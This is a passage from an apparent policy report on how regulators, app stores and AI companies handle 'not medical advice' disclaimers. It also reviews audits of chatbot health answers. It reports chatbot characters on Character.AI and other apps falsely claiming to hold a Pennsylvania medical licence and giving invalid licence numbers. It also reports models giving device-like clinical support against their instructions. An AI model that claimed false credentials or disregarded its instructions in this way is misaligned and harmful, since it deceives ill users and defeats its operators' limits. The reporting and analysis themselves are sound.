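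WHOOP kept the feature on sale for the eleven months between the two letters, although the FDA had mentioned seizure, an injunction and fines. Ahmed said many experts had told the company that removing the feature was the only way forward. A smaller company might have followed that advice, and its disclaimer would then appear to have failed completely.

### Deception law and the "robot lawyer"

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) does not need to show that a product belongs to a regulated category. Under its 1983 policy statement, a practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably on a point that matters to their decisions. If a company targets a particular group, such as children or seriously ill people, the FTC asks how a reasonable member of that group would understand the message.

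The FTC judges the overall impression an advertisement gives, so a true statement in small print may not correct a false headline. In *FTC v. Cyberspace.com* (2006), companies mailed millions of cheques, usually for $3.50. The small print said that anyone who cashed one was signing up for a monthly internet service. The companies billed about 225,000 people and small businesses, fewer than 1% of whom ever logged on. The Ninth Circuit held that the mailing was deceptive even though it disclosed the terms.

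A disclaimer can prevent deception if people notice it and it corrects the specific impression that would mislead them. For example, "This app does not treat depression" could work next to a claim about relaxation, but probably not at the bottom of a page headed "Your AI therapist".

DoNotPay, a subscription service, advertised itself as "the world's first robot lawyer", but its terms of service stated that its legal information was not legal advice. In September 2024, the FTC announced a complaint based on the advertising. The FTC alleged that the company had never tested whether the chatbot performed as well as a human lawyer, and had hired no lawyers to check its legal features. US advertising law requires a company to have evidence for a factual claim before making it, so the FTC did not have to show that any particular document was wrong.

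The FTC's final order, announced in February 2025, required DoNotPay to pay $193,000 and to notify people who subscribed between 2021 and 2023. It also bars the company from claiming to perform like a real lawyer without sufficient evidence. According to the FTC's summary of the proposed order, this restriction extends to claims about substituting for any professional service. DoNotPay settled without admitting or denying the allegations, as ABA Journal's *'Robot lawyer' website DoNotPay settles FTC claims it couldn't deliver on promises* reported.

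The FTC's order restricts what DoNotPay says about its product but lets it keep generating legal documents. A company that offered and advertised the same service as a drafting aid would have given the FTC much less to object to. Modest labelling therefore helps under deception law, as long as the advertising is equally modest.

### The FTC's companion-chatbot inquiry

In September 2025 the FTC ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta and Character Technologies, to answer questions about companion chatbots. It used section 6(b) of the FTC Act, which lets it collect information for a study without accusing anyone of breaking the law. According to Tech Policy Press, the FTC asked how the companies use disclosures and advertising to inform users and parents about a chatbot's features, intended audience and possible harms. It also asked how they enforce their terms and age restrictions.

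The inquiry had produced no report by June 2026, when FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson told MLex that he expected to publish one "sometime next year". These studies usually take about five years. Ferguson wants to understand the industry before bringing cases, and expects the companies' data to show what consumers think they are getting, which would help the FTC judge whether the companies' claims are false. That could be the inquiry's most useful result on disclaimers, because it could show whether users of a "therapist" character understand, as its notice says, that it is fiction. If many do not, the FTC would have a basis for calling the presentation deceptive.

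Ferguson's caution makes sense for novel questions, such as whether a companion chatbot is unfair to lonely users. It is less convincing for false claims about credentials. The FTC acted against DoNotPay without studying the whole industry, and a chatbot's false claim to hold a medical licence is at least as easy to check as DoNotPay's "robot lawyer" slogan. One complication is that DoNotPay wrote its own slogan, while a chatbot's claim may come from a character that a user designed.

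The FTC has also moved away from cases based on how a tool might be used. In December 2025 it set aside a 2024 order against Rytr, a writing tool that people could use to produce fake reviews, saying the complaint unduly burdened AI innovation. The maker of a general-purpose chatbot therefore risks FTC action mainly over what it says about the product.

The commission later opened a separate investigation of AI companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic. The investigation concerns possible unfair or deceptive acts, according to ABC News reporting cited in Bot Mutiny's *FTC Confirms Probe of OpenAI, Anthropic Over Consumer Risks* (2026). The subpoenas that followed in October were about safety incidents, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*. There is no sign that the agency is examining "not medical advice" labels.

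### State action over chatbots that pose as clinicians

Professional and consumer groups had asked for action before the states moved. In early 2025 the American Psychological Association urged the FTC to investigate chatbots that present themselves as therapists. That June the Consumer Federation of America and other groups sent the FTC and state authorities a complaint alleging deception and unlicensed practice involving therapist characters on Character.AI and on AI Studio, Meta's tool for building custom chatbots. The federation had built a character on Meta's platform and designed it not to be a licensed therapist, but the character still claimed a licence when a tester asked. An agency that receives such a complaint does not have to open a case or explain why it declined to.

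In August 2025 Texas attorney general Ken Paxton opened an investigation into whether Meta AI Studio and Character.AI had engaged in deceptive trade practices by marketing their chatbots as mental health tools. In response, Meta said it labels its chatbots as AI and tells users that the chatbots are not licensed professionals. Character.AI said it adds extra warnings when a character's name includes a word such as "psychologist" or "doctor". Texas began by demanding documents, an early step that does not establish that either company broke the law.

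Pennsylvania went to court on 1 May 2026. According to Pennsylvania Department of State's *Petition for Review in the Nature of a Complaint in Equity* (2026), a state investigator searched Character.AI for "psychiatry" and chose a character called Emilie, whose description read "Doctor of psychiatry. You are her patient." He wrote that he felt sad, empty and tired, and the character raised the possibility of depression and offered to book an assessment. When he asked about its credentials, it claimed to have a Pennsylvania licence and gave an invalid licence number. Users had interacted with Emilie about 45,500 times by mid-April.

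Pennsylvania accuses Character Technologies of practising medicine without a licence and asks only for a court order to stop it. The state's Medical Practice Act does not require proof that anyone was hurt. The company replied that its disclaimers tell users to treat everything a character says as fiction and not to rely on characters for professional advice (Levy, 2026, *Pennsylvania sues Character.AI*).

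That reply would be stronger against a deception claim, which depends on what users believe. The licensing law applies to anyone who practises medicine or offers to, and a doctor who told patients to treat a consultation as fiction would still need a licence. But the company can argue that it offered no consultation. "You are her patient" reads like the opening of a role-play, and an actor who plays a psychiatrist is not practising medicine. Pennsylvania's best answer is probably the licence number, because the investigator asked a factual question about a real state and got a false answer. The company could respond that a fictional character would naturally claim to be qualified. No ruling appears to have settled the point.

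Kentucky had sued Character.AI in January 2026 on a different theory. According to Bloomberg Law's *Character.AI Sued by Pennsylvania for Unlawful Medical Practice* (2026), Kentucky accused the company of exposing minors to harm in violation of state consumer law. A notice that the characters are fictional has little to do with most of that harm.

Character Technologies filed for bankruptcy in October 2026, and 40 attorneys general soon told the court that any sale would have to address safety and privacy problems. They wrote that the company had marketed a harmless entertainment platform "despite knowing that its chatbots posed serious safety risks", according to Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026). On their account, the entertainment label is part of the alleged deception and so cannot be a defence to it. The Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Seeks Consumer Protections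 in Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026) says that the states' investigation found potential consumer protection violations, though the filing was a notice and did not ask for a finding.

The states also objected that the company's limits on minors are voluntary, so a buyer could remove them. A buyer may be able to remove its disclaimers just as easily, except where state law requires a notice. Bankruptcy usually halts lawsuits against a company, but federal law lets governments continue to enforce safety and consumer rules, so Pennsylvania could still seek its order.

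### No FDA action against general-purpose chatbots

The FDA is not known to have taken public enforcement action, such as sending a warning letter, against the maker of a general-purpose chatbot over its health answers. The nearest thing to an explanation came from Marty Makary, then the FDA commissioner, on the day the agency released its wellness guidance. Karow quotes him as saying that companies whose software is "simply providing information" can do so without FDA regulation.

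Providing information is a poor dividing line between medical devices and other products, however. A pregnancy test only provides information, and the FDA regulates it as a device. A chatbot that reads someone's blood results and names the likely illness is closer to diagnosis than a fitness band that reports a number.

The WHOOP letter also makes the FDA's restraint toward chatbots harder to explain. If some people's use of a band to monitor hypertension proved that its disclaimers were ineffective, then widespread use of chatbots for medical questions should be evidence that "not medical advice" disclaimers are ineffective too. The FDA can distinguish the two cases because it based the WHOOP decision mainly on design, and the feature's only function was to estimate blood pressure, whereas people also use general-purpose chatbots for many non-medical purposes. This distinction is weaker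 for a chatbot's separate health section.

The FDA also has practical reasons for restraint. It could compare WHOOP's feature with monitors it had already cleared and quote a fixed page of marketing, but with a general-purpose chatbot it would have no cleared product for comparison and no fixed set of answers to quote. The agency would hesitate for these reasons, but they do not show that the products are outside device law.

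State authorities have been more willing to act against the makers of general-purpose systems. In June 2026 Florida's attorney general announced a wide-ranging civil suit against OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman. Ferguson praised the suit in the MLex interview while explaining why the FTC would study the market first.

### What a missing case can prove

Authorities tend to pick cases that they can prove or that have already caused public concern. DoNotPay had a slogan that could be checked, and Character.AI had been in the news over a teenager's death. *As Pennsylvania cracks down on AI* (White, 2026) describes a test by the news organisation Spotlight PA, in which chatbots on Talkie, Janitor, Kindroid, Replika and Nomi.AI also gave false Pennsylvania medical licence numbers. The reporter chose ready-made doctor characters or, where necessary, wrote descriptions to create them,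 so the test does not show how often ordinary users encounter such claims. At least six companies had products that behaved this way, and Pennsylvania sued only Character.AI, but the lack of a suit against the other five is not evidence that their products are lawful.

Some enforcement also leaves no public trace. WHOOP's meetings with the FDA became public because the company refused to back down. When a company agrees at the first meeting to drop a claim or reword its label, there is probably no public letter. The public record therefore underrepresents cases in which a regulator persuaded a company to change its label, and perhaps overrepresents cases in which the label failed.

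People who think the FDA should act generally cannot make it do so. In *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985), death-row prisoners asked the FDA to stop states from using drugs for lethal injections, a use it had never approved. The FDA declined, and the Supreme Court held that courts presumptively cannot review an agency's decision not to enforce. Private parties also cannot sue to enforce the federal device statute. Whether a general-purpose chatbot is a device may therefore stay undecided until the FDA chooses to raise it.

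A company cannot safely treat the FDA's silence as permission. The agency reversed its position on cigarettes in 1996 and could do the same with chatbots, using their makers' past advertising and usage data as evidence.

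## App-store policies and companies' terms of use

Apple and Google review phone apps before listing them in their stores, whereas the FDA reviews only some medical devices before sale. The stores' rules can therefore apply to health apps that no regulator has reviewed. Some of these rules require a disclaimer, so the disclaimer on an app's page does not always express its maker's own view of the product.

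### Apple's review rules for medical apps

Apple's *App Review Guidelines* cover medical apps under the heading of physical harm. Apple may review an app more closely if it could give inaccurate medical information or if people could use it for diagnosis or treatment. Developers must disclose the data and methods behind any claim that health measurements are accurate, and Apple rejects the app if it cannot validate them. It does not allow apps that claim to measure blood pressure or blood glucose using only the phone's sensors. A drug dosage calculator must come from an approved body, such as a hospital or drug manufacturer, or have approval from the FDA or a foreign counterpart. Apple revised the guidelines in June 2026, but ConductAtlas (2026), a site that compares versions of company policies, lists no change to the rule on medical apps.

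Disclaimers play a small part in these rules. Apps should remind users to check with a doctor before making medical decisions, but they must still meet the other conditions. Apple warns developers that describing an app as "for entertainment purposes" will not exempt it from the rule against false information and joke features, such as fake location trackers.

Two posts on Apple's developer forum describe app rejections that disclaimers did not prevent. In *Repeated Guideline 1.4.1 Rejections*, the developer of an AI chat app reports removing any wording that implied diagnosis or therapy and adding disclaimers in the app and on its store page. Apple still rejected it for giving medical advice without regulatory approval. The developer says the reviewers cited a greeting in which the chatbot said it was ready to listen. *App Rejected for Diabetes Risk Assessment* concerns a questionnaire that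 sorted users into diabetes risk categories. Apple asked for regulatory approval from every country where the app would be on sale, even after the developer strengthened the disclaimers.

Both accounts come from frustrated developers and don't include Apple's side. They suggest that reviewers consider what an app shows on screen as well as how its developer describes it, though a greeting is weak evidence that an app gives medical advice. The second developer also asked whether there was a recommended way to "position the app as wellness/educational instead of diagnostic", which would presumably have left the questionnaire unchanged.

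### Apple's medical-device declaration

Since 26 March 2026 Apple has required developers of some new apps to declare whether the app is a regulated medical device, according to MacRumors' *Apple Requires App Developers to Declare Regulated Medical Device Status* (2026). Developers of existing apps have until early 2027 to make the declaration, after which Apple will refuse their updates if they have not done so. The rule covers apps on sale in the United States, the United Kingdom and the European Economic Area.

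Under Apple's *Declare regulated medical device status*, a developer who answers "Yes" must provide a statement of use, instructions, safety information and, outside the UK, a registration number, which Apple displays on the app's page. A developer who answers "No" only has to click "Save".

Apple also lists signs that an app is a regulated device: the FDA has cleared or registered it, a European or British body has certified it, or the developer has certified it without outside review. All of these show that the app has already been through the regulatory system. A maker whose app legally ought to be a device, but who never applied, would find none of them and could answer "No" in good faith.

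Apple asks developers whether an app is a regulated medical device only if the app is in the Health & Fitness or Medical category, or if they report frequent medical or treatment information on the age-rating questionnaire. Many chatbot makers may therefore never be asked. ChatGPT is in the Productivity category, so whether Apple asks OpenAI depends on OpenAI's answers to the questionnaire.

ORCHA, which sells reviews of health apps, welcomed the new label but objected that it relies on self-declaration and that "visibility is not the same as validation". ORCHA would profit if stores had to pay for independent checks, but it describes the process accurately.

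European law gives the stores little reason to go further. EU guidance from 2025 lists what stores must collect from makers of medical device apps, including the intended purpose and a registration number. It also recommends a prominent "Medical Device" category to separate certified products from wellness apps, according to Osborne Clarke's *Life Sciences and Healthcare*. But the consultancy Casus Consulting explains that a store that only hosts other companies' apps does not count as an importer or distributor under medical device law and has no general duty to monitor them. The developer is therefore mainly responsible for a wrong "No", at least until someone alerts the store.

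Apple's rule for companion apps depends less on how the developer describes the product. Levytam (2026), in *Apple to Require 18+ Ratings for Dating Apps and Romantic Virtual Companions*, reports that all developers must answer new questions about such features by 12 January 2027. If the developer answers truthfully, a romantic companion will get an adult rating even if the developer calls it a wellness tool.

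### The disclaimer that Google Play requires

Every developer with an app on Google Play must complete a health declaration, even if the app has no health features. Google's *Provide information for the Health apps declaration form* lists stress management and relaxation under "Health and fitness", and symptom checkers, counselling services and addiction recovery programmes under "Medical". Regulated medical devices have their own category. Google reviews the answers as part of its ordinary app review.

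If a developer does not declare a regulated device, Google's *Health Content and Services* requires the app's description to include a prescribed disclaimer that the app is not a medical device and does not diagnose, prevent, treat or cure any illness. The app must also remind users to consult a health professional. Developers of regulated devices must provide proof of approval only if Google asks for it. In January 2026, Google added a "Medical Device" label for apps with EU certification.

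Google can therefore make the disclaimer a condition of sale without verifying that it is true. The developer of an addiction recovery app, for example, might select a medical feature on Google's form and then have to tell the public that the app does not treat any condition. Google would require the same sentence whether the app only counted sober days, in which case it could be accurate, or delivered a course of cognitive behavioural therapy, in which case it would be much harder to defend.

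Google's requirement weakens the disclaimer as evidence of what a maker intends. Careful and evasive developers must print the same words, so the FDA or a court would learn more from the rest of the page. The rule is still useful because buyers get a plain statement that the app is not a medical device, and Google has an easy ground for action if the description also promises a cure.

Apple's App Store rejects apps that claim to measure blood oxygen using only the phone's sensors, whereas Google Play accepts them if developers list the phone models they work on. For such apps, store policy may affect a developer's access to customers more than medical device law does.

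### What reviewers can check, and what audits have found

Reviewers can compare an app's screenshots and description with its features, ask for documents and try the app. Apple may refuse an app, remove it or expel its developer. Apple treats misleading marketing as grounds for removal even when it appears outside the App Store. Google can also reject or remove apps and close developer accounts.

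App-store reviews suit an app with fixed screens better than a chatbot. A reviewer who types a dozen messages sees only a small part of what the chatbot can produce, and the developer can later change the model on its own servers without submitting a new version. Apple bans hidden features and requires developers to describe new ones, but no developer could list every medical question that a chatbot will answer.

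Audits of the stores have found many health claims with little support. *An App a Day will (Probably Not) Keep the Doctor Away*, a study of 220 health apps in Apple's store, found that 44% stated they had evidence of effectiveness. More than 70% of those publicly relied on low-quality or very low-quality evidence. Mental health and diagnostic apps were especially likely to cite evidence from other settings or unpublished user figures. The study used a deliberately chosen sample and considered only publicly available evidence, so the percentages do not describe the whole store. Apple's review rules help explain the result, because they require data supporting the accuracy of health measurements but have no comparable requirement for a claim that an app reduces anxiety.

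A review of 41 AI dermatology apps, reported by the US health care journal AJMC, found ten that claimed to diagnose skin conditions, none with a scientific publication to support the claim. Two of the ten had no warning that results might be inaccurate and were not a formal diagnosis, which suggests that the other eight both claimed to diagnose and carried a warning. Of the 14 US-based apps, only two disclosed that they lacked FDA approval. These apps predate the stores' current declarations, which might have flagged some of them.

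*Artificial Intelligence–Based Mobile Phone Apps for Child Mental Health* analysed 27 AI apps from the two stores and found that 19 used cognitive behavioural therapy and only four were specifically for children. The researchers classed 25 as clinically proven, a far more favourable result than in the audit of 220 apps, though the two studies used different tests. If any of these apps is not a regulated device, Google's policy now requires its maker to state that it does not treat any medical condition.

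### Copilot and "entertainment purposes"

Microsoft's terms for Copilot took effect on 24 October 2025, but the entertainment clause attracted wide attention only in early April 2026, when social media users began sharing it. Microsoft's explanation that the clause was "legacy language" is accurate but incomplete. ITPro's *'That language is no longer reflective of how Copilot is used today'* found that versions from 2023 onwards had described Microsoft's online services as being "for entertainment purposes". But Microsoft revised this wording when it rewrote the terms in October 2025, about six months before calling it outdated. The new terms, which Microsoft said were meant to be clearer and simpler, stated flatly that Copilot was for entertainment only.

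The clause covered the standalone Copilot apps, the Copilot websites, and conversations with Copilot through other Microsoft or third-party apps. It did not cover Microsoft 365 Copilot, the version for organisations, unless a particular service stated otherwise. The Next Web's *Microsoft calls Copilot ‘entertainment only’ while charging $30 a month for it* (2026) overstates the contradiction, because $30 is the price of the business product, which the article notes is outside the clause.

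Microsoft's consumer terms for Copilot were hard to reconcile with a product meant only for amusement. They described shopping through Copilot and "Actions", automated tasks that Copilot carries out for the user. They also made users solely responsible for those tasks and their results, which makes little sense if the product's only purpose is amusement.

A Microsoft spokesperson promised in April to change the phrase in the next update. In a transparency note for individual users dated 18 August, Microsoft (2026) listed eleven "intended uses" for Copilot. One is creating poems, jokes and images, and the others include research, analysing files, comparing products, and sending email or scheduling meetings on the user's behalf. Microsoft also says that people should review Copilot's answers before acting on them, and that AI does not replace professional help with depression or suicidal thoughts.

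A court asking what consumer Copilot is for would probably give the August list more weight than the entertainment clause, because the list is more specific and fits the advertising. The list could still cause Microsoft some difficulty in Europe. It names no medical, legal or hiring use, but it excludes very little besides illegal activity, and that may not satisfy the European Commission's draft guidelines on high-risk uses.

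### What five companies' policies forbid

A usage policy prohibits certain uses of a product and lets the company suspend accounts that break it, whereas a disclaimer tells users what not to rely on. OpenAI's usage policies, in force since 29 October 2025, prohibit the "provision of tailored advice that requires a license", such as legal or medical advice, without appropriate involvement by a licensed professional. News outlets reported this as a ban on medical and legal answers. Karan Singhal, who leads OpenAI's work on health AI, replied that the rule was not new and that ChatGPT's behaviour had not changed. Earlier policies had already placed a similar rule on developers who built products with OpenAI's models, and had also named financial advice.

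It is not obvious who breaks the rule when a person asks ChatGPT about their own rash. The user has only asked for advice. If anyone has provided it, ChatGPT has, and OpenAI presumably does not mean to prohibit its own product's answers. The most sensible reading is that the policy prohibits using ChatGPT to run an unlicensed clinic or law practice and does not address private questions, which are far more common. For those, OpenAI's separate terms of use include an instruction not to treat the answers as a substitute for professional advice.

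The other companies draw the line in different places:

- **Anthropic** requires a qualified professional to review output, and requires disclosure that AI was involved, when a business uses Claude to give consumers medical, legal or financial guidance. Its policy of September 2025 exempts wellness advice on subjects such as sleep, stress and nutrition, much as the FDA does.
- **Google's** policy on prohibited uses of generative AI, from December 2024, targets automated decisions that harm people's rights in fields such as health care, finance and law when no human supervises them. Its general terms tell users not to rely on its services for professional advice.
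- **Meta's** AI terms have told users not to solicit medical, financial or legal advice at all. Read literally, this prohibits one of the most ordinary uses of a chatbot.
- **Character.AI** has barred characters that give medical, legal, financial or tax advice.

*Curbside Chatbots* (2026), an audit of the mental health interventions that chatbots recommend, cites the OpenAI and Anthropic policies as of September 2026. Their effective dates had not changed by then, so both policies were in effect for most of the year in which the two companies expanded into health.

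Meta and Character.AI had the strictest written policies, yet both hosted characters that posed as therapists. In their June 2025 complaint, consumer groups argued that these characters broke the companies' own rules. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, had said in an interview the month before that people without a human therapist would have an AI one. He was making a prediction about AI in general, but oral statements can be evidence of intended use, so the remark could create legal risk for Meta.

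### Stated uses of ChatGPT Health

In January 2026, OpenAI introduced ChatGPT Health, a separate space where users can connect medical records and apps such as Apple Health. OpenAI said the feature was designed to "support, not replace, medical care" and was not intended for diagnosis or treatment. In the same announcement, it promoted the feature for understanding test results, preparing for doctors' appointments, and planning diet and exercise. It also said that more than 230 million people a week were asking ChatGPT about health, and that it had worked with over 260 doctors.

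The disclaimer and the promotion can both be accurate, because explaining what a cholesterol test measures or suggesting questions for a doctor is not diagnosis. They are harder to reconcile when someone uploads abnormal results and asks what is wrong, because a useful answer would name possible illnesses. A regulator could also cite the medical records connection as a design choice with little purpose outside health.

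OpenAI did not offer the feature in the European Economic Area, Switzerland or the UK at launch. Privacy law may explain this just as well as device law does. In the same month, Anthropic began letting US subscribers connect health records to Claude and promoted similar uses, such as summarising a medical history.

### Terms set beside promotion

The table compares the labels on five products with the uses that their makers, or the developers who build on them, present to the public.

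| Product | Label | Promoted or presented use |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft Copilot for consumers | For entertainment only (October 2025 terms) | Research, documents, email, shopping |
| ChatGPT Health | Not for diagnosis or treatment | Understanding test results, preparing for appointments |
| A therapist character on Character.AI | Treat everything as fiction | Counselling by a "licensed" professional |
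| MedGPT, a customised ChatGPT | For research, not safe for clinical use | Medical help, implied by the name |
| Replika | Friend or companion | Companionship |

Copilot is the easiest case, because Microsoft itself has disavowed the label. *Is This Chatbot Safe and Evidence-Based?* describes a Character.AI character that claimed to be a licensed counsellor with experience since 1999, above a small notice that the character was fictional. Anyone looking for a therapist would probably read the credentials first. The company's best argument is that a user wrote them, but this would be less persuasive if the company knew such characters were popular and kept them available.

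*Manipulation and the AI Act* (2025) mentions *MedGPT* in a footnote and quotes its developer's warning that it is "NOT safe for clinical use". People are likely to expect a medical tool from the name, and nothing about a public chatbot store suggests that its visitors are researchers. The warning may well be sincere, but the developer could have made it much more believable by choosing another name.

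Replika, a companion app, shows the opposite pattern. *Manipulation and the AI Act* quotes a user who reports being depressed when they first used it, and concludes that EU law cannot treat Replika as a medical device because its maker explicitly intends it as a friend or adviser. That conclusion is sound if the maker promotes Replika only as a companion, but it would become doubtful if the company advertised users' recoveries from depression.

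### The case for the companies' limits, and the objections

The companies have reasonable grounds for this wording. A general model makes mistakes, its maker does not know who is asking, and people would be misled if they thought a doctor was responsible for its answers. Refusing to discuss health or law at all would also do a lot of harm, especially to people who cannot afford a professional. Singhal made this argument for OpenAI, describing ChatGPT as a resource that helps people understand legal and health information while professionals remain responsible for advice.

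Critics object that companies keep the benefit of professional-looking answers and leave users with the risk. The objection is strongest where a company forbids a use that its product readily performs and its marketing encourages. A company could not reasonably suspend everyone who asks about a symptom, so a rule like Meta's gives users no realistic guidance. The company can still cite the rule after something goes wrong, as OpenAI cited its terms in *Raine*.

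Companies' limits on use would be more credible if the companies enforced them. A company could show that it removes custom chatbots with false professional titles, or that it closes accounts used to sell legal documents without a lawyer. OpenAI's store had many customised versions of ChatGPT with healthcare titles, which suggests that oversight there was light. A title does not prove that a chatbot gives advice requiring a licence, but a reviewer could have found those titles with a keyword search.

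## What deployed chatbots say and how people use them

A chatbot writes a new answer to each question, and that answer may not repeat the limits in the company's terms of use. Some researchers have put the same medical questions to many models and counted how often the answers included a warning. Others have studied records of real conversations, or reports from people who believe that a chatbot harmed them. This evidence can show how common a warning or a use is, but measuring how warnings affect users takes an experiment.

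### How often answers carry a disclaimer

For *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models*, Sonali Sharma, Ahmed Alaa and Roxana Daneshjou compiled 500 medical questions that people commonly type into search engines and symptom checkers, 100 on each of five subjects: symptoms and treatment, emergencies, medication safety, mental health, and test results. Between February and April 2025, they sent each question three times to models from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, xAI and DeepSeek. They counted only explicit statements of the model's own limits as disclaimers.

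The share of answers with a disclaimer fell from 26.3% for the 2022 model to 12.4% for models released in 2023, 7.5% for 2024 and 0.97% for 2025. Answers from OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and xAI's Grok 3 contained no disclaimers.

These averages make the trend look smoother than it is. Models are grouped by release year, and the 2022 figure comes from a single model, GPT-3.5 Turbo. Among the 2024 models, Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash had a disclaimer rate of 57.2% and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet 2.5%, so the developer seems to have mattered at least as much as the year. Rates also varied by subject. GPT-3.5 Turbo's was 80.7% on mental health but only 0.3% on medication safety, which includes questions about drug interactions.

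The researchers also submitted 500 mammograms, 500 chest X-rays and 500 skin images, with questions such as "What does my mammogram mean?" They report that the share of answers with disclaimers fell from 19.6% for 2023 models to 1.05% for 2025 models. The 1.05% figure is hard to reconcile with their results for Gemini 2.0 Flash, a 2025 model that included disclaimers in its answers for 26.9% of mammograms, 68.8% of X-rays and 26.0% of skin images. A simple average of the four 2025 models would be about 10%. The decline is much clearer at OpenAI, where the rate on mammograms for successive versions of GPT-4o fell from 11.7% in May 2024 to 1.7% in August and zero in November.

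Sharma and colleagues found that models with more accurate diagnoses gave fewer disclaimers. Newer models tend to be more accurate and may have lost their disclaimers for other reasons, so this does not show that companies removed warnings because the models had improved. The researchers could not identify the cause because companies do not publish how these safety features work. Sharma and colleagues recommend including a disclaimer in every medical answer, with wording that reflects how serious the question is.

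These tests reached the models through programming interfaces, so they missed notices that consumer apps always show on the screen, such as the line below ChatGPT's text box. A rate of 0.97% therefore does not mean that 99% of users saw no warning. How a company displays its warnings also matters. Gregory reported in the Guardian article *Google puts users at risk by downplaying health disclaimers under AI Overviews* that Google was playing down warnings that its medical summaries may be wrong. Google has said that the summaries indicate when it is important to seek expert advice.

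### Why referrals stayed common while disclaimers fell

Advice to see a doctor is much more common than a disclaimer. Reis, Agha-Mir-Salim and colleagues, in *Disclaimers and Referral Patterns for Medical Advice Across Urgency Levels*, used 227 questions that patients had sent to online doctors. All described undiagnosed symptoms for which the patient had not yet seen anyone in person. A doctor and a psychologist rated 77 questions as low urgency, 110 as intermediate and 40 as high.

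In July 2025 the researchers put the questions to four models and graded the 908 answers on a five-point scale:

1. no disclaimer and no referral
2. a general disclaimer
3. advice to see a professional if the symptoms persist or get worse
4. plain advice to see a professional
5. advice to do so urgently

Claude Sonnet 4 and Grok 3 gave plain or urgent referrals to a professional in 89% of their answers, GPT-4o in 88% and DeepSeek-V3 in 74%. All four models gave stronger referrals as urgency rose. Only 4 of the 160 answers to high-urgency questions gave anything weaker than a plain referral. DeepSeek-V3 gave no referral in 7% of its answers, more than twice the rate of any other model.

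Reis and colleagues did not check whether the medical content was correct, and they used GPT-4o to grade the answers, including its own. Its grades agreed moderately to substantially with those of two doctors. The models tended to recommend a doctor for minor complaints. In 15 of the 308 answers to low-urgency questions, they told the user to seek help urgently. Too many referrals could waste doctors' time and lead users to stop taking the advice seriously.

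A fall in disclaimers to under 1% and a referral rate near 90% can both be right, because the two teams counted different things. Sharma's team did not count advice to see a doctor as a disclaimer. Reis's team gave each answer the highest grade it reached, so an answer with both a disclaimer and a referral counted only as a referral. An answer that said only "Make an appointment with your GP this week" would count as having no disclaimer in Sharma's study and as an explicit referral in Reis's. The questions also differed, since Reis's team used only personal accounts of symptoms and Sharma's included general questions about drugs and test results.

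*Curbside Chatbots*, the November 2026 audit of mental health advice, tested 41 models on 19 cases covering conditions from insomnia to schizophrenia. Researchers at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston and other institutions wrote each case in three ways, as a clinician describing a patient, a relative describing a loved one, and a person describing themselves, and asked the models what they would recommend. Of the 35,055 answers, 85% advised consulting a professional and 11% stated that the model was not a doctor or not qualified to give medical advice.

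The rates varied widely between models, even those from the same developer. The table shows some of the results for cases in the patient's own words.

| Model | Answers advising a professional | Answers with a disclaimer |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 100% | 0% |
| Claude Fable 5 (Anthropic) | 99% | 2% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash (Google) | 93% | 1% |
| Grok 4.6 (xAI) | 100% | 40% |
| Qwen 3.5 Plus (Alibaba) | 99% | 91% |
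| Qwen 3.8 Max (Alibaba) | 100% | 4% |
| Mistral Small 4 (Mistral) | 62% | 1% |

The researchers found no clear pattern across developers or model generations, so disclaimers have not simply disappeared from newer models. The 85% referral rate may be somewhat too high, because the language model that did the counting found referrals in 85% of a sample of 200 answers, while human coders found them in 74%. The human coders also disagreed with each other about nearly a quarter of the answers.

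Models recommended a professional in 66% of answers to the clinician's wording, compared with 95% of answers to the other two wordings. Giving clinicians fewer such warnings is sensible, but the models were responding only to the style and content of a message, and people who aren't clinicians can also write in clinical shorthand.

### Answers that resemble medical device output

An answer that includes a referral can still do what a medical device does. In a 2025 study, Gary Weissman of the University of Pennsylvania and colleagues tested whether two language models would give clinicians decision support of the kind the FDA regulates. *How AI's Growing Role in Nursing Raises Questions About Safety*, an article from the university's health policy institute, Penn LDI, reports that the models gave device-like support even when the researchers told them not to. This happened most often in simulated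 emergencies, where a clinician would have little time to review the basis for a recommendation.

Weissman's result suggests that a model may produce output that falls under device law even when instructed not to. A disclaimer in the terms of use is weaker still, because it does not constrain the model's output. But the study tested only two models, and newer ones may follow such instructions better.

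*Curbside Chatbots* covers newer models but does not apply the FDA's criteria for devices. The models named about 14 treatments or other resources per answer, from prescription drugs to helplines, and advised against fewer than one in ten of them. The study also measured how often they recommended lisdexamfetamine, the only drug the FDA has approved for binge-eating disorder. When the patient's version of the case asked whether any medication would help, 79% of answers recommended it. When the patient asked more generally for recommendations, 18% did, compared with 92% for the clinician's version.

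The models also included a dose more often when answering clinicians than when answering patients or relatives. Of the 265 answers that recommended the drug to patients or relatives, 4 included a dose and 191 mentioned a prescriber. Of the 240 that recommended it to clinicians, 70 included a dose. The wording of the cases may explain part of the gap, because the clinician's version named the diagnosis and the patient's version described it in everyday language.

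A company could argue that a chatbot that names an approved drug and refers the user to a prescriber only repeats what a good health website says. The counterargument is that a chatbot, unlike a website, answers after the user has described their symptoms. On the scale in the FDA's 2026 discussion paper, these answers might fall between general information and a treatment recommendation.

### Health questions in real conversations

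Records of real use are scarce because most conversations are private. For *How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?*, Roy Chowdhury and Garimella (2026) paid 1,252 ChatGPT users in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan, recruited through a crowdsourcing platform, to donate their complete histories. The histories contained 202,590 conversations from December 2022 to February 2026. Of these, 15,555 (7.7%) were about health, and 60% of the users had at least one such conversation.

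General health information was the most common type of question, making up 28% to 49% of health conversations, depending on the country. Questions about symptoms made up 15% to 18%, and questions about a particular condition and its care 12% to 16%. Emotional wellbeing ranged from 1.8% of health conversations in Nigeria to 17.2% in Brazil, which would be about 2% of all Brazilian conversations. These users were paid volunteers, mostly young men in India and Pakistan, so the figures are not nationally representative.

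Roy Chowdhury and Garimella also cite a 2026 study of more than 500,000 health conversations with Microsoft's Copilot. About one in five concerned the user's own symptoms or conditions, and one in seven concerned the health of someone the user cared for, often outside clinic hours. Microsoft's October 2025 consumer terms described Copilot as for entertainment only.

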